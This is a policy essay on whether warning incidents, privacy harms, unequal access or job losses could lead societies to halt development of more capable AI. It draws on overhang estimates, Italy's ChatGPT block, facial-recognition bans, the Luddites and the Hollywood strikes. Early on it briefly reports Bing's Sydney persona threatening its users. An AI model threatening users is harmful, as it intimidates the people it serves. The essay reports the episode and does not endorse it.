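Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, thought Soares had focused on the wrong audience. They expected a warning incident to matter mainly by changing what AI companies did. Two other readers, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, gave rough estimates. Larsen put the chance of a warning incident at under 10 percent, and the chance that one would shift resources toward safety and make developers more conservative at about 80 percent. Lifland gave a 75 percent chance that one would occur, a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan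 ready, and a 35 percent chance that they would have the influence to carry it out. Larsen's figures multiply to under 8 percent and Lifland's to about 13 percent. Both wrote quickly, and the reactions they had in mind could fall far short of a halt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since paused some model work and delayed a release after the July break-in, which fits what Hubinger and Shah expected better than it fits Soares's pessimism.

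Anyone who wants to dismiss a warning incident can also do so, because by definition nothing terrible happened. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, on the writer Gwern's website, gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. Some people saw a sign of danger, while others saw a minor bug or found it funny, since Sydney could not carry out its threats. Microsoft patched the behaviour, people got used to similar episodes, and they took the lack of consequences as evidence that there had been nothing to fear.

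*Warning Shots* (2026) is more hopeful about governments, and argues that people compare AI with the wrong cases. Politicians could safely wait for a disaster before acting on most other dangers, whereas a single AI incident could kill them along with everyone else. The essay predicts that they will treat AI as they would a possible war once they understand this. It points out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both at least professed to want complete disarmament. Fear for their own survival got these governments' attention, but they couldn't agree on the details of disarmament, and both went on to build enormous arsenals.

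Soares and Yudkowsky themselves mention a precedent for a drastic response. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A fairly small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one. The size of the harm may then matter less than who has a proposal ready. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that the mood in AI policy seemed to shift after the July break-in, even though little about the break-in was new.

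### Why a refusal might not hold

A government alarmed by AI might still not try to stop it. In a footnote, Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. From the government's standpoint, an American AI+ would be risky, but a Chinese one would be far riskier. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race once governments recognized the potential consequences.

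This was an informal conversation among people whose job is to think about foreign threats, so it is weak evidence of what a president would do. The reasoning still matters, because even a government that has adopted restraint and still fears AI+ would have a motive to abandon that restraint if it suspected that a rival was about to build AI+. The reasoning is much weaker if both sides expect AI+ to destroy whoever builds it, or if each can check that the other has stopped.

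Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make a more general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of arguments that AI could be catastrophic. They cite the military and commercial incentives to build more capable systems and the pressure to do so before anyone else. They conclude that disinclination and active prevention are likely to be "local and temporary" unless some global organisation has the power to enforce a permanent moratorium. They also find little reassurance in the other kind of defeater, because a disaster big enough to end progress toward superintelligence permanently would probably itself be a global catastrophe.

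Bales and colleagues give this argument only a few sentences. It concerns whether restraint would be permanent, and they don't deny that it could last for decades. Restraint may also not require a world organisation. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and could put pressure on the smaller states that relied on them for protection. Yudkowsky, whom another participant quotes, agrees that control by a few great powers helped, but thinks AI is a harder case because it produces wealth, which bombs do not, and more capable AI produces more of it. He adds that uranium is not available everywhere, while better software could keep reducing the hardware that anyone needs to build AI.

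### Overhang

A pause might also lose some of its effect when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. If governments banned larger training runs for five years while chipmakers kept improving chips, developers could use all the improvements at once when the ban ended. Capabilities might then jump to where they would have been without the ban, and people would have less time to adapt to each step.

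A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gave an example of a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would let a given budget buy 64 times as much computing power. If algorithms improved just as fast, the effective gain would be 64 × 64, or 4,096. If developers also became willing to double their spending each year, the largest training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times as large as the largest before it.

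The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The two graphics cards behind the fourfold figure came out about two years apart. At that pace, three years would improve the hardware by a factor of 8 instead of 64, and the total would be about 4,000 if the other figures stayed the same. The essay itself disputes a more basic assumption, that chips and algorithms would keep improving at full speed. If the biggest customers could not train bigger models, companies would invest less in chips, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Other commenters replied that demand for chips would stay high, because people would still want them for video games and for running existing models. Most of the inputs would therefore keep growing if the pause only capped the largest training runs, but not if it halted advanced chipmaking.

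There is little historical evidence for a large jump. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases and found none, although the discussion that followed allowed for partial exceptions, such as land speed records.

A pause can delay superintelligence even if developers later catch up fully. Suppose a ten-year pause begins in 2027. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2032, the pause delays it by at least five years, however fast developers move afterwards. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2057, and developers are back on the old trend by 2040, the pause does not delay it. The overhang argument is therefore weakest against people who expect superintelligence soon, who are also the people most likely to want a pause.

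### The arithmetic of duration

Chalmers wrote that it was "not obvious" that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding that would be. Suppose that in every year there is the same chance *p* that restraint lapses, because a government changes its mind, a treaty collapses or a secret project succeeds. The chance that restraint is still standing after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* here are only illustrative, since nobody has measured it:

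| Yearly chance of lapse | Still standing after 20 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent | Almost zero |
| 1 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent |

Restraint with a 5 percent risk of failing each year would almost certainly fail within the centuries that Chalmers's argument allows, though a government could reasonably call such a policy stable. The yearly risk would have to be about 0.23 percent for restraint to have an even chance of lasting 300 years. The risk also grows with the number of capable developers. If five developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the restraint in a given year, the combined risk would be about 4.9 percent.

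The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that *p* is constant. Inspectors get better at detecting violations, officials build careers on enforcing a treaty, and people who grow up with a prohibition may never think of breaking it. If the yearly chance of lapse were 5 percent in the first decade and halved each decade after that, restraint would have about a 36 percent chance of surviving a century, compared with 0.6 percent if the yearly chance stayed at 5 percent. Its chance of lasting indefinitely would be almost as high as its chance of surviving the century.

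The yearly chance could also rise. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more groups build advanced AI, and a growing overhang would increase the reward for breaking the rules first. On the other hand, governments that foresaw a sudden jump might be more afraid to lift the limits. Enforcement would have to improve faster than building became easier to keep the chance falling for generations, which is a good reason to doubt that restraint could be permanent.

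It is a much weaker reason to dismiss restraint altogether. If restraint had a constant 5 percent chance of ending each year, it would last 20 years on average, which is long enough for researchers to learn a good deal about controlling advanced systems. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that progress may catch up only gradually and partially after a slowdown, leaving some of the delay in place. The same commenter thinks a pause would be useful only if people spent it setting up institutions to manage the risk afterwards. Such institutions could also make it easier to agree on another pause.

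## Whether privacy loss and unequal access turn people against more capable AI

Privacy is one of the oldest complaints about AI, and regulators, cities and companies have acted on it many times since 2019. The demands and outcomes in those cases show whether objecting to a harm leads people to oppose more capable AI. Unequal access is harder to interpret, because people who lack access to a technology often want more of it.

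### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data while it investigated a possible breach. ChatGPT went offline in Italy. According to Fortune (2023), the authority said it did not want to hamper AI's development but stressed that companies must follow the European Union's privacy rules.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data and ask users their age. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training and correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to state a valid legal basis for training on users' data and plan a system to keep out children under 13. None of the conditions required OpenAI to make ChatGPT less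 capable or delay a successor. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

Some Italians got around the block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the block and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a smaller drop in productivity, 8.7 percent, in a sample limited to a short period around the ban. It also finds that Italian searches for "VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location, rose during the ban and fell back afterwards. Professional developers had an unusually strong reason to want ChatGPT, so their behaviour is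 weak evidence about Italians who had never used it. But it does show that a privacy regulator can block a service whose users don't share its objection.

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court held the case belonged to the Irish regulator, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision had been the only final enforcement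 decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched. The same article says the 2023 block had more practical effect than the fine, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

Italy also took the most restrictive privacy action of 2025. In January the Garante blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban excluded the service from the Italian market because the company failed to engage with European privacy rules. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an Italian company can still run one without sending any data to China. DeepSeek also kept releasing new models, and work on more capable systems continued elsewhere.

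### What people will pay for privacy

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they give it up. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein measured part of this gap in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to the shopper's name, then offered to swap it for the other. About 52 percent of those given the anonymous card kept it, but only about 10 percent of those given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

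The choice was the same for both groups, so the difference came from where they started. People seem to defend privacy they have more strongly than they try to recover privacy they have lost. This is evidence against the idea that past privacy loss will lead people to refuse more capable AI, since those who lost privacy may already be used to it. However, a shopping record is much less sensitive than a medical record, and individual choices are an imperfect guide to politics. Someone who thinks it pointless to avoid a service that everyone else uses might still vote for a law against it.

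### Bans on facial recognition

American cities offer a stronger test, because many of them banned some uses of facial recognition outright. San Francisco was the first, in May 2019. Its ban covered all 53 city departments but exempted the airport and the port, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. Businesses could still use facial recognition, and police could still use footage from private cameras. Biometric Update's *Portland, Oregon bans face biometrics for businesses and local police* reports that Portland's 2020 ban covered private businesses too. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but no new ones in 2022 or the first half of 2023.

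Some of these bans have since weakened. San Francisco's voters expanded police surveillance powers in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), which strongly criticizes the measure, says it left the city's 2019 ban ineffective. The privacy group Secure Justice is suing the city for violating the ban. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit alleging that police evaded the ban by using civilians as proxies. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) found that police in several Massachusetts cities with bans could still use facial recognition results from other agencies.

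New Orleans shows how a rise in crime can undo a ban. The city prohibited facial recognition in 2020, but in July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request it for violent cases (Police Magazine, 2022). Officers then went beyond the new rules, secretly receiving live alerts for two years from Project NOLA, a private camera network that can recognise faces on the street. A councilman withdrew a proposal to expand facial recognition in 2025 (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails showing that officers were still sending photographs to the network in November 2025, months after a supposed pause.

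The companies' limits have lasted better. In June 2020, during the backlash against police violence after George Floyd's killing, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition for the foreseeable future and Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, as Fortune (2020) reported. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) quotes Microsoft's promise not to sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. Amazon's moratorium was still in the May 2026 service terms of its cloud division, AWS, and Microsoft's documentation still tells customers not to use its facial recognition by or for an American police department. The Verge reported in 2023, however, that IBM had signed a contract with the British government for a biometric system that would include facial recognition.

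Amazon's moratorium is also narrow. It covers face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations and exempts searches for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the FBI uses the same software and that Amazon says this doesn't break the moratorium. Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* adds that Amazon has promoted other companies' surveillance tools to police, including one that tracks faces in video. Amazon could keep the moratorium for years at little cost because it could still earn money from police in other ways.

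Companies seem to obey a law when it is clear and covers businesses. Amazon planned to disable a face-recognition feature of its Ring doorbell cameras in Portland, Illinois and Texas, which have stricter rules on biometric data, but was still launching it everywhere else.

### What the protesters wanted

Campaigns against police surveillance revived in 2026, largely because of the federal immigration crackdown. Residents of several cities wanted local police to stop using licence-plate cameras because they feared the data would help with deportations (Michigan Public, 2026). San Diego's council dropped surveillance cameras in November (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*).

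Morales and Gutierrez's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026) traces a year of dispute between police who favoured the technology and residents who opposed it. More than 60 residents came to a hearing in February 2026 and learned that police were still using facial recognition although they had not finished the policy meant to govern it. The police chief banned it less than 24 hours later. Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that the ban was to last until the policy was complete, and that the department still considered the technology useful but valued public trust more.

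The residents made two complaints that would lead to opposite views of more capable AI. Some said the software makes mistakes, especially with Black faces, which a more accurate program would fix. Others feared the government would use it to track protesters and immigrants, and greater accuracy would make that worse. So privacy loss can give people a reason to oppose better AI, at least in surveillance.

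Even so, their demand concerned what the police did. Nadiyah Johnson, who told the hearing that "guardrails do not fix the core problem", runs a technology organisation herself. When the county sheriff also decided against using facial recognition, she said the decision was "not a retreat from innovation", as FOX6's *Milwaukee County Sheriff's Office won't use facial recognition tech* reported. A US Senate bill that EPIC (2026), a privacy group, endorsed in February would stop immigration officers from acquiring or using facial recognition, but would leave developers free to improve it. Rutgers' *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) lists many other American restrictions, all of them on use, from warrant rules for drones to a ban on predictive policing in Santa Cruz, California.

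People can also blame a harm on something other than the technology. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly identified her. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work," not the software. This explanation did not help him or his officers, but it protected the facial recognition program.

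People can refuse to use a technology for a long time without holding back its development. In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition on the street, and it failed to identify anyone in their database. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that this failure helped discredit the idea. He found only three small American jurisdictions that had deployed it publicly before New Orleans, and says Chicago and Detroit bought similar systems but never turned them on because they expected public opposition. American cities therefore mostly avoided live recognition for more than 20 years, while facial recognition improved greatly.

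Limits on police use of AI would also cost developers little income, because police are a small market. Biometric Update puts the potential market for police technology at more than $11 billion, only part of it for AI, while the leading developers are spending hundreds of billions.

### Could limits on training data slow capability?

Privacy law generally governs how companies collect, use and share information about people. European law, for example, requires a legal basis for processing personal data and gives people the right to see, correct or erase it. These rules don't depend on how intelligent a system is. If a company trained a weak model on stolen medical records and a far more capable one on records that patients had agreed to share, a privacy regulator would have reason to stop only the weak one.

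AI models learn from data, however, so a strict enough limit on data would also limit capability. European regulators have tried mild limits. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical safeguards. X, formerly Twitter, agreed in 2024 to permanently stop using European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Neither restriction stopped the release of new models. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Meta released Llama 4 that April, during its pause.

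How much data would a regulator have to remove to make a real difference? A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a rough answer. It estimates a model's average error *L* in predicting text from its number of adjustable parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, *D*:

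*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Increasing either *N* or *D* reduces the error, so a developer with less data can compensate to some extent with a larger model. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. For Hoffmann's own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives these results:

| Share of training data removed | Model size needed for the same error | Computing needed |
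|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.2 times | 1.07 times |
| 50 percent | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 90 percent | No size is large enough | Not applicable |

Losing a tenth of the data would add a minor expense, and losing half would add a serious one that a rich company could still afford. Losing nine-tenths would limit the developer unless it found other data or a better training method. The formula treats all text as equally useful, so it could understate the effect of losing a small but valuable source, such as medical records for a medical model. It also predates much of the industry's use of AI-written text, which can partly replace human data.

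Privacy law could unintentionally limit AI capabilities. A rule that required consent from everyone whose personal data appeared in a training set could exclude a large share of the web from training. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came closest to requiring consent in 2023, but it let training continue by also allowing OpenAI to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. To slow the most advanced systems, a consent rule would also have to apply in the United States and China, or developers could train there.

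### Unequal access as a demand for more AI

People in richer countries use AI more. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that countries with 1 percent higher output per person used the company's model Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. Poorer countries may still catch up, since OpenAI reported that same month that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

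Governments of countries that are behind in AI have mostly sought more of it. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali adopted a declaration calling for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. In 2024 India's government approved a national AI programme, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, that rents advanced chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. Cheap open-weight models meet some of the same demand. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, which Italy had blocked, two to four times as much as people in other regions.

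These demands make a lasting capability limit less likely. Each successful national programme adds people who know how to build AI, and some of these programmes could eventually produce another capable developer. A country that has just gained access might also see a limit as a way for richer countries to keep their lead. It could accept a limit far above what it could build itself, but that limit would have to restrict the countries that are ahead.

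### Unequal access as an objection to concentrated power

People can also see the same inequality as a reason to stop AI development. Someone may have cheap access to a chatbot and still object that a few companies control it and collect most of the profit. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres for AI. One of his stated reasons was to ensure that the technology benefited everyone and not only the richest. Like town-by-town refusals, a national moratorium could slow development by limiting computing power.

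This makes concentrated power a more promising source of resistance than privacy. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Extreme centralisation of power was among the five risks with the highest expected severity, while loss of privacy was not. The experts gave both power centralisation and "inequality & unemployment" more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. But the survey had no question about whether anyone should stop building AI, and a person can rate a risk as severe and still think the answer is to share control more widely.

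Some remedies for concentration in the AI industry, such as breaking up the largest companies or funding public alternatives, could make a halt less likely by leaving more organisations able to build advanced systems.

The people best placed to stop building more capable AI may also be the least affected by these harms. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in AI safety often mistakenly treat work on privacy and private concentrations of power as marginal to the field. If this attitude is common, a safety researcher who would quit over the danger of superintelligence may not see a data leak or a monopoly as a reason to quit.

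### Evidence that would change the picture

The clearest evidence that privacy loss deters development would come from people who kept objecting after the privacy problem was fixed. Suppose a hospital's patients turned against an AI program because it leaked their records, and the hospital replaced it with a more capable one that ran entirely on the hospital's own computers. If the patients still opposed the new program because it was more capable, their objection would have spread beyond privacy. A regulator could provide similar evidence by refusing to let a company train a more powerful model even though the training data was lawful.

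Researchers could also compare people whose data an AI company had leaked with similar people whose data had not been leaked. If the first group were more supportive of limits on training, rather than only of data protection, that would show that the leak had changed their view of AI development, particularly if the difference lasted for years.

If a government or community turned down cheap access to advanced AI and asked that nobody build it, that would be good evidence that unequal access turns people against more capable AI. A demand to halt training would also count if its supporters kept making it after they gained a share of the profits or control. If they dropped the demand once they had a share, inequality would have been a reason to bargain over AI, and development could continue on the new terms.

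## Whether job displacement leads to resistance that blocks technology

A worker who loses her job to a machine has a stronger motive to resist than a shopper whose records leak, and improving the machine won't help her. Workers have fought labour-saving machines for centuries and sometimes kept them out, so we can study when resistance works.

### Political power and the Luddites

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey distinguishes technologies that help workers produce more from those that replace them. He argues that what happens to the second kind depends on "the societal distribution of political power" (quoted in an LSE book review). In a 2019 interview with Aviva Investors, *The technology trap*, he says that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often banned machines. Craft guilds had political influence and opposed anything that threatened their jobs, and monarchs sided with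 them. *Automation and its enemies*, by Frey and Rahbari, reports that many European cities banned automatic looms in the 17th century because they feared unrest. British governments were the first to side with inventors, which Frey thinks might explain why Britain industrialised first.

The Luddites were English textile workers who lost out from that change. They began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. Frey considers their resistance rational. They were middle-income craftsmen whose work went to children in factories, and cheaper cloth fell far short of making up for their losses.

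Workers also petitioned Parliament to block the machines, without success. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, quoted by The Victorian Web, thought the legislature "ought not to interfere" in such cases. But Parliament did interfere to protect the machines. It considered the existing penalties ineffective, so in March 1812 it passed *The Frame Breaking Act*, which made breaking the frames used to knit stockings punishable by death. During the debate, recorded in Hansard, one member objected that the law might lead to men's deaths without preventing the offence. The government sent 12,000 troops against the rioters, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsular War in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

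Most of these workers could not vote. Frey told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that people therefore "voted with sticks and stones", and that the gains from factories took about seven decades to reach most of the population. He thinks democracies can correct course more easily, and gives the example of the United States in the late 19th century, when public anger at corruption and at the new technology monopolies led to a professional civil service and then to the Sherman Antitrust Act. Those reforms changed who held power over the new industries, but Americans kept using the technology. Giving workers more political power may therefore change the terms on which a machine spreads without stopping it.

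Frey's thesis is also hard to test if historians judge who held power by which side won. A better test is to measure where machines were introduced and what workers did about them.

### The Swing riots

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, did this for the largest wave of unrest in English history. Before mechanisation, farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand, which supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot in the name of a mythical leader, Captain Swing. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

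To test whether the machines had caused the riots, the two economists searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in the others.

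That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest. The economists therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew badly on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil got more machines. Soil had no clear connection with unrest before 1830. Using only the differences in machine use that soil explained, the economists found that each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

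This figure is too large to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is inflated partly because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised them in only 36 of those. If the records were equally incomplete everywhere, the true effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

In parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for factory jobs, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in remote ones. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. The economists treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method did not work well in the smaller samples.

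The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the riots may still have slowed the adoption of machines. In an earlier draft, the economists estimated that between 1832 and 1853, farmers in a parish at an average distance from the attacks adopted 42 percent more threshing and mowing machines than farmers in a parish where rioters had broken machines. The published article leaves this estimate out, so the estimate deserves less weight than the other findings.

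If the estimate is right, labourers with almost no formal power slowed the spread of machines around them for about two decades. But farmers elsewhere could still buy the machines, and manufacturers could keep improving them. English farms eventually mechanised threshing. A frightened farmer in Kent could keep the machines out of his own barn, but he had no say over what engineers built. An employer today who avoids AI for fear of a strike is in much the same position.

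### What Hollywood's unions won

Hollywood writers and actors won the best-known labour victory over AI so far. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118, with AI among the main issues for both. Under the writers' agreement, AI cannot be credited as a writer, and studios cannot use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios cannot force writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they receive came from it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes or uses a digital replica of them. A studio that wants to use an entirely artificial performer in place of a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

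These agreements limit only how studios use AI. A studio may buy the most capable model available, and its obligations stay the same if next year's model writes much better dialogue. The writers came closest to limiting capability when they reserved the right to argue that studios may not use their scripts to train AI. Even if the writers won that argument, developers would lose only a small part of their training data.

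Later contracts and laws have extended the same approach. In 2025, video game performers ended a nearly year-long strike with an agreement that requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use replicas of striking performers to make new material. A California law that took effect in January 2025 voids some vaguely worded contracts that would let a company replace a performer with a replica. Since June 2026, advertisers in New York have had to disclose when they use artificial performers.

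Lawmakers have been similarly cautious about other occupations. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, draws on a collection of three years of state bills about AI. Most of the bills about work would restrict how employers use AI to monitor workers or to make decisions such as hiring and firing. Even modest proposals can fail, as when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have required human oversight when employers used software to discipline or dismiss people.

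The unions also succeeded because studios could not make films without writers and actors. If a future model could do most of that work, a strike would cost the studios much less. Workers therefore have the most bargaining power before AI can replace them, when many may not yet feel threatened. If they lost that power, they could still vote, which the Luddites could not.

### Jobs that never appeared

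Recent American data suggest that AI may be reducing employment, though not mainly through layoffs. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which compares white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026), there are now about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

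They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing supports their caution, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before many employers could have reorganised work around it. Entry-level jobs provide better evidence for AI's role. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

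*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds that among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. EPI's *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (2026) reports that layoffs fell slightly in September 2026 while new entrants still struggled.

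Workers who keep their jobs may be losing pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's model Claude. In the occupations where workers used Claude most, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They think firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff.

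The Free Systems essay questions whether AI has damaged the job market for graduates. It points out that unemployment among recent graduates first rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and says the gap probably reflects the growing number of people with degrees.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, people who were never hired would be hard to organise. A layoff happens on a particular day, to people who know one another and can name the employer responsible. Someone who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing can't tell which jobs AI eliminated and which went to better candidates. She has no colleagues to organise with and can't strike, and unions mostly represent people who already have jobs. People may also fight less for a career they never had than for one they already have, just as the shoppers in the gift card experiment defended privacy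 they already had more strongly than they tried to gain it.

Many of these graduates will also find other work. A graduate who hoped to join an accounting firm and now manages a shop is worse off, but she is more like the labourer who could move to a factory town than the one who had nowhere to go. Official statistics may not show her problem, because she counts as employed, and if she gave up looking for work she would not count as unemployed either. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that unemployment is surprisingly difficult to measure precisely, and that policymakers need to measure it to know how many jobs have been lost to AI.

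There may be more anger than this suggests, partly because graduates have parents who vote. The Free Systems essay cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, who found that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so a shortage of first jobs could influence many people whose own work is safe. Frey adds that many knowledge workers are unprepared for the status they would lose if AI took over their work or let less skilled people do it for lower pay.

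The essay predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. It admits that the threshold is arbitrary but bases it on voting patterns. The president's party has recently lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. The American labour force has roughly 170 million people, so two points is about 3.4 million. The 1.5 million missing jobs would amount to less than one point even if everyone who might have held them were unemployed.

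### What employers and investors gain

Employers benefit from the same changes that harm workers. Threshing machines raised landowners' profits, and during the Industrial Revolution the rate of profit in industry doubled while many wages stagnated. Something similar may be happening in American offices. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar sectors kept growing over three years while employment in them shrank. These sectors produce more than 40 percent of American output with about 20 percent of the country's workers.

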